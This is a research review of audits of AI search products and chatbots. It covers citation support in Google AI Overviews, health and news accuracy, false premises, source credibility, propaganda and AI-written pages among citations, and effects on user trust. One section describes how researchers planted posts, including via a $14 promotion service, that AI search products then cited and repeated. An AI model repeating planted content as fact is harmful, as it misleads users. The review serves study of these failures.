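The last three labels together cover 11.0% of claims. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so most contained at least one claim that their sources didn't support, but just 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

The figure of 11.0% could be too high. The software did not read pages on social and video platforms, which made up 14.2% of Google's citations. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, 5,158 unsupported claims would remain, or 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because it counts a claim as supported even when a page the software could read contradicts it.

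Even so, 5.3% isn't a strict minimum, because the software often read the pages cited for weather forecasts hours or days after the overview appeared, by which time the forecasts had changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to this delay.

The figure could also be too low. Two people rechecked 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with two, one labelled "clear" and one labelled "vague". In both cases the model had rated the support too highly. If one in 20 of all the "supported" verdicts were unsupported, the true figure would be about 15%. But two errors are too few to base an estimate on, and the claim labelled "clear" may have belonged under "vague" rather than unsupported.

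None of these labels measures whether a claim is true.

### AI Overviews on health questions

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should contain and avoid. An answer might gain 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

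The overviews contained 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point with any citations attached to it. About half (50.6%) could be checked against the pages they cited. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no citation. The rest were headings, conversational remarks, or statements that could not be checked because a cited page was unreadable.

A small open model called HallOumi judged 47.1% of the checkable statements to be supported. Agnoli and colleagues then had people judge 100 statements. HallOumi had accepted 76.1% of the statements that people found supported (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.9% of those that people found unsupported (its specificity). A standard formula uses these two rates to correct the result:

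corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. That figure leaves out factual statements that had no citation. With those included, about 40% of factual statements linked to a page that supported them.

The share of overviews that cited no sources was 6.4% for low-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk ones, where a poor answer could do more harm. The difference was much smaller among short questions, so it is probably due in part to the many long ones.

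GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' lists, and they earned 38.2% of the available points. They earned 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points. These scores don't mean that most of what the overviews said was false, since even among the lost accuracy points, 89% were for missing content. The lists were also designed for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews.

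For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. More worryingly, 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% referred the user to care with appropriate urgency.

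The correlation between an overview's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% and those with citations 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that some cited pages may be out of date, or that the model may answer mostly from its training or look for citations only after writing the answer. Asking the same model the same questions without retrieval would help to tell these explanations apart. Errors by the two grading models would also hide a weak relationship, and there was a slight one on short questions (0.06).

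### Why the two support rates differ

Two audits tested AI Overviews within six months of each other. One found support for 89% of claims, and the other found support for about 57% of cited statements.

Much of the gap probably comes from which pages the auditors checked. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from pages attached to the statement being checked. Suppose an overview's first paragraph cites a museum's notice about winter hours, and its second paragraph gives the closing time but links to the ticket shop. The closing time counts as supported under the first method but not the second. The first method is better for finding out whether the overview made claims that its sources don't contain, while the second is closer to the experience of a user who clicks the nearest link.

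The unit of counting also matters, and could raise or lower the result. If a bullet point lists four facts and the page contains three of them, Xu and colleagues would count three supported claims and one unsupported one. HallOumi scored whole sentences, and a statement passed if at least half of its sentences did. The bullet point would pass if each fact had its own sentence, but might fail if all four were in one.

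HallOumi was also stricter than people, while Grok was, if anything, more lenient. The correction accounts for HallOumi's strictness only approximately. In a test that *The New York Times* featured in April 2026, HallOumi classified 67% of statements in AI Overviews as supported, which is between the two audits' results.

The subject alone can't explain the gap. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, health had the highest support rate of any category, at 94.8%, although only 74 overviews were about health. But the two audits used very different questions. About two-thirds of the trending searches were about sport or entertainment, and most were three words or fewer. HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described symptoms and circumstances. Within the health audit, though, complexity made only a modest difference. Support fell from 52.2% on the simplest questions to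 46.3% on the most complex (before correction). On short, single questions it was 49.9%.

The gap is therefore probably due more to the different methods than to the different questions. Running both methods on the same overviews would settle this, and both teams have released their data and code.

### The limits of machine grading

Checking 98,020 claims by hand would cost too much, so large audits use models as graders. The number of claims can then make a result look more precise than it is. In the health audit, the raw support rate of 47.1% has a 95% confidence interval of 46.1% to 48.2%. Allowing for HallOumi's errors widens the interval to between 45.3% and 68.6%. Nearly all of the uncertainty in this wider interval comes from having only 100 human judgements, so checking another 10,000 statements with HallOumi would hardly narrow it.

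Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In grading health answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more (0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1) than physicians agreed with one another (0.681). Some of the disagreement is therefore about medicine and would remain with any grader.

When people checked how Grok had split 100 overviews into claims, they found that it had invented none but had left out about one fact in six. The 11.0% figure excludes those missing facts. If vague or awkward sentences are both harder to split and less likely to have support, the audit would understate how often claims lack support.

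### Fresh news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested accuracy instead. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they turned that day's BBC reports into questions with five possible answers and put them to six chatbots with web search. The 2,100 questions were in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A correct answer counted no matter which website it came from.

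They also wrote questions with a false premise. One was based on a BBC article that described who the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were. The altered question asked for the make-up of the group of six survivors and offered the description of the victims as one option. Another option was "Insufficient information to answer". Four of the chatbots each answered 100 such questions in English.

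| Chatbot | Ordinary questions correct | False premises noticed | False-premise questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions are impressive for events only hours old, but the multiple-choice options raised them. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Users don't supply five possible answers with their questions, so the lower figure is the better guide to accuracy in everyday use.

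Turning off search lowered accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. But search also caused most of the errors. In 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had failed to find relevant content, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Misreading the right page accounted for only 3.3%. These shares are uncertain because three models classified the errors, and all three chose the same cause for just over half of them. Search failures are also hard to separate from model failures, because the model writes the search queries and often chooses among the results.

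Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the languages but only 79.3% in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, describes a question about the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. A chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry website that gave 10–12%, so a user who opened that page would find support for the answer. The searches all came from servers in the US, which may have made English pages more likely to appear. BBC Hindi also covers more local stories, and chatbots answer questions about those less accurately in any language.

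Claude detected 78% of the false premises but often chose a wrong option anyway, which suggests that detecting a false premise and answering correctly are partly separate skills. When GPT-5 failed, it typically accepted the premise and built on it. That is more dangerous for users than Claude's failure, because a warning at least gives them a reason to doubt the answer.

A test by NPR, the US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, gave a more favourable result. It put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the error. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots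 mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that AI summaries above search results did worse. The results of the two tests are compatible. Journalists had probably already debunked many of the propaganda stories, so a search would find the correction, whereas nobody had published a correction of the details that researchers had just altered in the other test.

### Journalists' judgements of news answers

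Journalists and other experts often judge more than whether an answer is right or wrong, and they report much higher failure rates. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one such study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

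The result that made headlines was that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Since the 45% includes sourcing problems, the 20% is fairer to compare with other measures of accuracy.

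The study followed a smaller one by the BBC from February 2025, and beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports some improvement between the two. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round by early December 2026. Repeating the same method is the most direct way to measure progress.

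Forum AI's study from May 2026 shows even more clearly how much the results depend on the grading standard. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", while nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed without containing a factual error. Bias and source selection are harder to judge than whether a date is right, and reasonable graders may disagree about them. A factual error in about one in three election answers would be serious by itself, but this rate can't be compared with Suzgun and colleagues' results, because a chatbot has many more chances to make a mistake in a long answer than in a choice among five options.

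### AI search, deep research and legal tools

In 2024, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested how ChatGPT's search feature credits publishers. According to a summary by Xu and colleagues, ChatGPT confidently named the wrong source in most of the cases tested. Suzgun and colleagues cite a second test by the same pair, from 2025, as part of the evidence that citations routinely fail to support the claims beside them. Both tests predate the products in the 2026 audits, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

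In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary AI search with *deep research*, a mode in which the system searches many times and writes a long report. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine products. Experts contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were about public controversies and were often phrased to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The table shows the results for the deep-research products and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

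| Product | Relevant statements that no listed page supports | Citations that the linked page supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The two GPT-5 rows suggest that the mode can matter as much as the company. But deep research isn't reliably better. The other four products in that mode left most of their relevant statements unsupported, compared with 23–47% for the three ordinary AI search engines, from Perplexity, You.com and Microsoft.

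These figures deserve less weight than those for AI Overviews. The grading model's verdicts on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts. Some numbers are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research gave about six citations per answer, and 58% of them linked to a page that supported the cited statement, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support from any listed page. This is possible only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the grader considered irrelevant. *DeepTRACE* also gives two different figures for Gemini's citations, 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

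*Hallucination-free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, assessed leading AI tools for legal research, which can search a publisher's own collection of cases and statutes instead of the open web. Xu and colleagues cite it as evidence that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations or citation errors.

### The audits side by side

The table lists the audits from 2025 and 2026 with measured results, the most recent first. Where the date of the test is unclear, it gives the date of publication.

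| Audit | Date | Products | Questions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | AI Overviews | 3,611 about health | Cited statements that their own links support | 56.7% |
| | | | | Physicians' points earned | 38.2% |
| NPR and NewsGuard (Huo) | Published August 2026 | Six chatbots, four search engines | 30 about foreign propaganda | Resistance to false claims | Chatbots better than search engines |
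| Forum AI (Bloomberg Law) | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots | Over 3,100 about news | Election answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | AI Overviews | 55,393 trending searches | Claims that no cited page supports | 11.0% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Six chatbots | 2,100 about that day's news | Correct choice among five options | 69.0–95.6% |
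| EBU and BBC | Published October 2025 | Four chatbots | Over 3,000 answers about news | Answers with a significant problem | 45% |
| | | | | Answers with a major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | Nine AI search and deep-research products | 303 debate and expert questions | Citations that the linked page supports | 31–79% |

Each row uses a different measure, so the last column can't be used to tell whether products are improving or to rank companies. Gemini came last in the EBU study, mainly because of its sourcing. A few months later, a Gemini model came first in a test on fresh news that gave no credit for sourcing.

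### Objections to the audits

Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several newer models since the February news test, and GPT-4o mini was already old when Suzgun and colleagues included it for reference. Past progress suggests that old error rates overstate current ones. On an earlier test of fresh news, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024, while the best in the February test scored about 95%, though the questions differed. There is little reason to think the health audit is outdated, since it is less than three months old. There is also less evidence that the citation support results are outdated than that the accuracy results are, because none of these audits measured support twice with the same method, so they don't show how fast it is improving.

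The complaint that auditors ask unusually hard questions is partly fair. Suzgun and colleagues designed their false-premise questions to mislead, and they describe the results as suggestive, not as a measure of routine behaviour. More than half of the questions in *DeepTRACE* were about controversies. But people do misremember the news, so everyday questions can contain false premises too. Some audit conditions also made the task easier than everyday use: the BBC is prominent on the web, the questions named the date and the exact detail wanted, and the chatbots could choose from a list of answers.

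The answer key can also be wrong or too narrow. For example, one BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, so a chatbot that answered with the usual figure of 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles) could be marked wrong. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also scored highest, so it may have had an advantage. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that any advantage was at most about one percentage point, but an advantage of that size would exceed its lead over Grok 4.

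Access to sources also affects the results. The BBC tells AI companies' software not to collect its pages, so companies that comply have to find the same facts elsewhere. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. GPT-5's low score may therefore partly reflect compliance rather than a weaker model, but Claude reached 90.4% without citing the BBC.

An audit may not test the exact product that people use. Suzgun and colleagues sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces with search switched on. The consumer apps may give the chatbot different instructions, use a different model or not search. Venkit and colleagues used the public websites because the programming interfaces did not provide everything they needed. Neither approach includes a user's saved memories or earlier conversation.

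The most important gap is the lack of a human baseline. Suzgun and colleagues wanted one but found it impractical to have people answer the questions while the news was still fresh. Without it, 90% is hard to interpret, because a person with a search engine and five minutes might do better or worse, especially in Hindi. Citation support has no baseline either. Nobody in these audits split newspaper articles or encyclopedia entries into claims and checked them against their sources, so it is unclear whether 11% is high for a summary of several web pages. The NPR test comes closest to a fair comparison because it included search engines, but it had only 30 questions on one subject. A baseline would help people decide whether to use a chatbot at all. Even without one, the audits are useful to someone who already has an answer and needs to know how often such answers are wrong.

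Google describes AI Overviews more confidently than the evidence supports. In a 2025 document that Xu and colleagues quote, Google says that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" because they draw on search results, and that they appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The document predates both audits. The first statement is vague enough to be consistent with 11% of claims being unsupported. The second is harder to reconcile with the health audit, in which Google showed an overview for nearly every question and more often left out citations when the risk was high. Xu and colleagues conclude that the system performs better than its critics often claim and worse than Google's description suggests.

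### Pages that a product reads but does not show

All the audits of citation support start from the displayed links, which are not a full record of what the system read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examined about 14,000 real interactions with AI search systems. Perplexity typically visited about a dozen relevant websites but cited only a few. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its responses. On an average question, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar model each left about three relevant websites uncited. GPT-4o appeared to leave out far fewer, but probably only because its logs showed less.

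Some answers cite no source. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a paper from a marketing company, Tannenbaum (2026) asked a ChatGPT model 16 questions ten times each with web search available. Answers to four of the questions never included a citation but could still name particular brands. The names may have come from training or from pages the model read without citing, and the data can't show which.

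The opposite also happens, as when Microsoft's search product left more than a third of its listed sources uncited in *DeepTRACE*.

If no displayed page supports a claim, an audit may label it "unsupported", but the model may have taken it correctly from a page it did not cite rather than invented it. This difference matters a lot for judging accuracy but little to a user who wants to check the claim, because none of the links leads to the evidence in either case.

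## Audits of the sources that AI search relies on

Researchers have to judge the sources themselves as well as citation support, because an answer can accurately repeat what a propaganda site says. They usually look up a reliability rating for the whole website, since checking thousands of pages would take too long. The rating is only a rough guide to any single page, as a good newspaper sometimes publishes a wrong article and a Facebook post may come from a hospital.

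### The spread of AI Overviews

A poor source does more harm when more people see answers based on it. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same set of about 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and again in 2025, eventually covering 243 countries. Google showed AI Overviews in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 by late 2025. The exceptions included France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba. In most of the 229 countries, an overview appeared for 55–70% of the searches, but in Iceland it appeared for only 7.4%. The rate in the United States rose from 42% to 67%.

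The frequency of overviews also varied by topic. Worldwide in 2025, they appeared for 65% of general-knowledge searches, 58% of health searches and 13% of shopping searches. The largest change was for Covid searches, from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues attribute this to an order President Trump signed in January 2025, which ended federal efforts against Covid misinformation online. They may be right, but their measurements were more than nine months apart, so they don't show when the change happened, and only 74 of the searches were about Covid. It matters more to users that overviews showed references for only 50% of Covid searches, compared with 92% of other searches.

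These rates are far higher than the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches in the US. More than half of the gap arises because Google shows overviews much more often for questions, which made up two-thirds of the searches by Aral and colleagues but 8% of the trending ones. If two-thirds of the trending searches had been questions, their rate would have been about 46%. Among trending searches, overviews were much rarer for politics (7.5%) than for health (26.6%) or hobbies and leisure (46.1%).

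### Whether AI Overviews cite better websites than ordinary search

Aral and colleagues also compared the websites that overviews cite with those in Google's ordinary results. The overviews linked to significantly fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones. They also linked to fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the sites cited by overviews scored higher for credibility than the links on the first page of results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.732, while all the first-page links averaged 0.611. On the same scale, Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

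Both findings can be right. They most likely differ because the studies compared the overviews with different sets of search results. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search. Half of these led to social media and similar sites where almost anyone can post, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. When they counted only the links near the top, the overviews' advantage disappeared.

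| Ordinary links included | Average score of overview citations | Average score of ordinary links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

(The overview scores vary slightly because each row includes only searches with rated sites on both sides of the comparison.) An overview cites better sites than a user would find by scrolling through the whole page, but slightly worse ones than they would find by clicking the first result. Aral and colleagues compared overviews with the ordinary results that come with a text snippet, which was probably a shorter list with fewer social media posts.

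The findings also depend on how sites are rated. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which had rated only about a fifth of the sites. They merged its "medium" category with "low", so an outlet with patchy sourcing counted the same as a conspiracy site. With millions of search results, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

Still, the choice of rating service can't fully explain the overviews' higher scores, because Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings and the overviews again scored higher. On sites that two other rating systems covered, the overviews' advantage shrank to less than 0.01 on the original scale. Presumably those systems mostly rate news outlets and leave out social media, where the difference is largest.

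The remaining differences are the dates and the searches. Aral and colleagues finished collecting results in November 2025, four months before Xu and colleagues started, and Google may have improved its choice of sources in between. Trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment, which attract many social media posts. To separate these explanations, someone would have to apply both methods to the same searches.

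The two teams also seem to disagree about how varied the sources are. Aral and colleagues found that overviews favoured the 1,000 most visited websites more than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found that overviews were less concentrated than ordinary results. The five most common sites received 20% of citations in overviews, compared with 47% of links on the first page of results. Social media may explain this difference too, since a few huge platforms account for so many of the first-page links.

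About 30% of the sites that overviews cited did not appear anywhere on the first page of results, so a user can't judge an overview's sources by glancing at the results beneath it. These sites scored slightly higher than the rest. Better sources wouldn't necessarily make the answers more faithful, because Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the claims.

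### Disputed claims and propaganda sites

Sources that are good on average can still be poor on subjects where people deliberately publish falsehoods. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to each chatbot in six different wordings in the second half of 2025, for a total of 600 conversations per chatbot.

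| Chatbot | Links per answer | Links to credible sites | Links to low-credibility sites | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Only about one in 50 of GPT-5's links went to a low-credibility site, but about one in seven of its answers cited at least one disinformation site. Part of the reason is that it gives so many links, which may look reassuring but also make a bad one more likely.

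The war in Ukraine was one of the worst subjects, with 4.6% of GPT-4o's links going to low-credibility sites, compared with 1.3% on health. Together, the four chatbots cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

In half of the conversations, the simulated user believed the false claim and wanted confirmation. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility links was 2.7% in these conversations and 1.8% in the others, but the margins of error overlap, and the other chatbots changed less. The difference was larger between GPT-5's modes, with a share of 0.4% in its slower "thinking" mode and 2.2% otherwise. However, GPT-5 switched to thinking mode automatically, and in only 58 conversations, so the questions in those conversations may have been different.

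Vykopal and colleagues also found that low-credibility sites supported at most 1.4% of the statements in any chatbot's answers. Such statements tended to cluster in the same answers. When a Qwen Chat answer cited at least one low-credibility site, about 60% of its factual statements relied on such sites.

These figures don't show how often a chatbot endorsed a false claim, because it might cite a propaganda page to show where a rumour started. Most answers also cited a fact-checking site, from 63% of Qwen Chat's to about 90% of GPT-5's. Fact-checkers had already checked all 100 claims, so good sources were available, but such sources are probably harder to find for newer rumours.

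### AI-written pages among the citations

Readers can't tell from a website's reputation whether a person wrote a particular page. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged about 16% of them.

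The share of cited pages that were flagged ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot, with Perplexity at 9.4% and Gemini at 14.7%. As in the previous audit, the number of links also matters. ChatGPT cited about 15 pages per answer, so even its low share means roughly one flagged page per answer, about the same as Gemini.

The true share could well be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 older texts by people and 200 new texts by AI models. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos tried it on 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text, it missed 31%. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This assumes that AI did write all 105 articles, which nobody could confirm.

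The program may also have raised false alarms. It raised none on 200 older texts, but that doesn't rule out an error rate of about 1% on newer ones, and it might flag an article that a person wrote and then had AI polish. The flagged pages included some on the US government's archive of medical papers and on a United Nations site. Allaham and Diakopoulos could not tell whether AI had written these pages well or badly.

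The researchers did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, and an AI-written page can be correct. But a chatbot may present another model's error as outside evidence. Factually, a site with 28 flagged pages, describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, and its homepage carries the warning "Accuracy is hard." Someone who reads only the chatbot's answer wouldn't see that warning.

### False claims that reach answers through search

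Fact-checkers start with a falsehood that is already spreading and see whether a chatbot repeats it. For *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact used Google's image search to look up stills from misleading videos, which supposedly showed events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza or that year's Air India crash. For at least ten of the videos, the AI Overview failed to recognise that the footage wasn't genuine or made false claims about it. In four cases it repeated the claim that had spread with the video on social media.

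A year later, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims online, both before and after it published articles about them. The earlier errors are easier to excuse, because a search may find only the rumour until a fact-check is published, but the later ones mean that publishing a correction isn't always enough. Neither investigation gives an error rate, since both set out to find failures.

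In August 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from its own database. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of cases, Gemini in 17%, Copilot and Mistral in 37%, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. The exact figures suggest about 30 prompts per chatbot. If so, the gap between Copilot and Perplexity is only three answers, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is too wide to be plausibly due to chance.

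Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that some chatbots were spreading more falsehoods than they had the previous August. It attributes the increase to companies making their chatbots decline fewer questions and giving them access to the web. Both changes also made the chatbots more useful for some prompts.

Web access alone can't explain these results, though. Perplexity was already a search product in August 2024, when it debunked every false claim, but a year later it repeated almost half of them. In the audit by Vykopal and colleagues from about the same time, it had the most credible sources of the four chatbots. The two audits used different prompts, but a high average rating for sources evidently doesn't prevent a chatbot from repeating the particular falsehoods that NewsGuard selected.

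The August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard used only false narratives from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*), so its results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 rates. The chatbots' good results in that test could still reflect real progress since 2025.

### Content placed online for chatbots to find

Some people now publish material specifically so that AI search will pick it up, and companies sell this as a service called generative engine optimisation. Much of this material is ordinary marketing, but the same approach can spread falsehoods.

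Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how often AI search products cite and repeat newly published posts. In April 2026 they posted articles on public websites about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an established topic, then questioned ten products for a week. Eight of the ten cited the posts about the invented concept. Across all three subjects, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited the posts, and 7.5% repeated distinctive details from them.

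The rates were higher once a product had found the posts. This table includes only answers given on or after the day a product first cited a post on the subject.

| Subject of the posts | Products that cited them | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating its details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

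Products also differed in how often they used the posts about the invented concept. Grok cited them in 93.7% of its answers and repeated their details in 53.3%. ChatGPT cited them in 35.0% and repeated details in 10.0%. Perplexity cited them about as often as ChatGPT but never repeated a distinctive detail, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited none of them.

The invented concept is close to a worst case because no other page on the web mentioned it, whereas the posts on the established topic had to compete with everything other people had written. Few users would ask about a concept that doesn't exist, but they might well ask about a new online shop or food supplement they had seen advertised, and the only pages about it might come from the seller. The invented product is the nearest test of that situation, and its results are less alarming. The three AI search products that cited it within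 the week were all Chinese, and they seldom repeated its details.

Planting content can also be very cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a promotion service $14 to publicise an invented research topic. The service put out 13 posts, and within an hour an AI search product had cited one and repeated details the researchers had made up. One purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such campaigns succeed. The experiments also recorded only citations and repeated details, so some answers may have included a warning.

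### Whether a user could spot a poor source

Readers can recognise some poor sources from the link alone. Most people know that almost anyone can post on Reddit or YouTube, and someone who follows the war in Ukraine may have heard of News Pravda. But many cited sites are obscure. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, more than half of the websites appeared only once among thousands of citations.

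Readers can learn little about the quality of a source from the wording of an answer, because the model can summarise a medical journal, an advertisement and a propaganda page in the same confident prose. The number of times an answer cites a page is not a reliable guide to the page's quality either. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found in *CITECHOICE* that a page received about 0.5 more citations per answer when its text had headings and lists than when it made the same points in plain paragraphs.

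Sometimes the user has no source to examine. Half of the overviews on Covid had no references. Of the answers that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected, 8.8% had no citations, as did 11.6% of those to health questions.

Opening the link may not help either. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement that AI had helped write them. Searching again can also mislead. The $14 campaign spread its posts across five websites, so a user seeking a second opinion could have found several pages that agreed, all from the same seller.

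None of these audits involved real users, so they don't show how many people would be suspicious. A careful reader could find out who published the page and look for a source with no stake in the matter, which should work for claims that fact-checkers have already covered. For an invented product, no independent source exists, and a user who sees only the chatbot's answer may never learn that.

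## Experiments on how citations affect users' trust

Links could lead people either to check an answer or to believe it without checking. To find out which effect is larger, researchers show people the same answer with or without links. If they assign people to the two groups at random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the links.

### Links, labels and highlighting in AI search

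In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults the answers to nine search queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). The answers came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews, and every group read the same text. They told one group that these were ordinary search results and the others that AI had written them. Some of the AI groups also saw links, coloured highlighting, the share of users who had found the answer helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

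Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased each answer was from 1 to 7, and the trust score is the average of these five ratings. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each addition to a plain AI answer changed the scores.

| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text labelled as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
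| Links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| An explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral have only weak evidence for their conclusion that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. When they randomly reshuffled the group labels 500 times, a difference in trust as large as the real one appeared in 27% of the shuffles. The evidence is much stronger for the difference in willingness to share, where the figure was 2.4%, and for the effect of links on trust, where it was 3%. But the effect of links is tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

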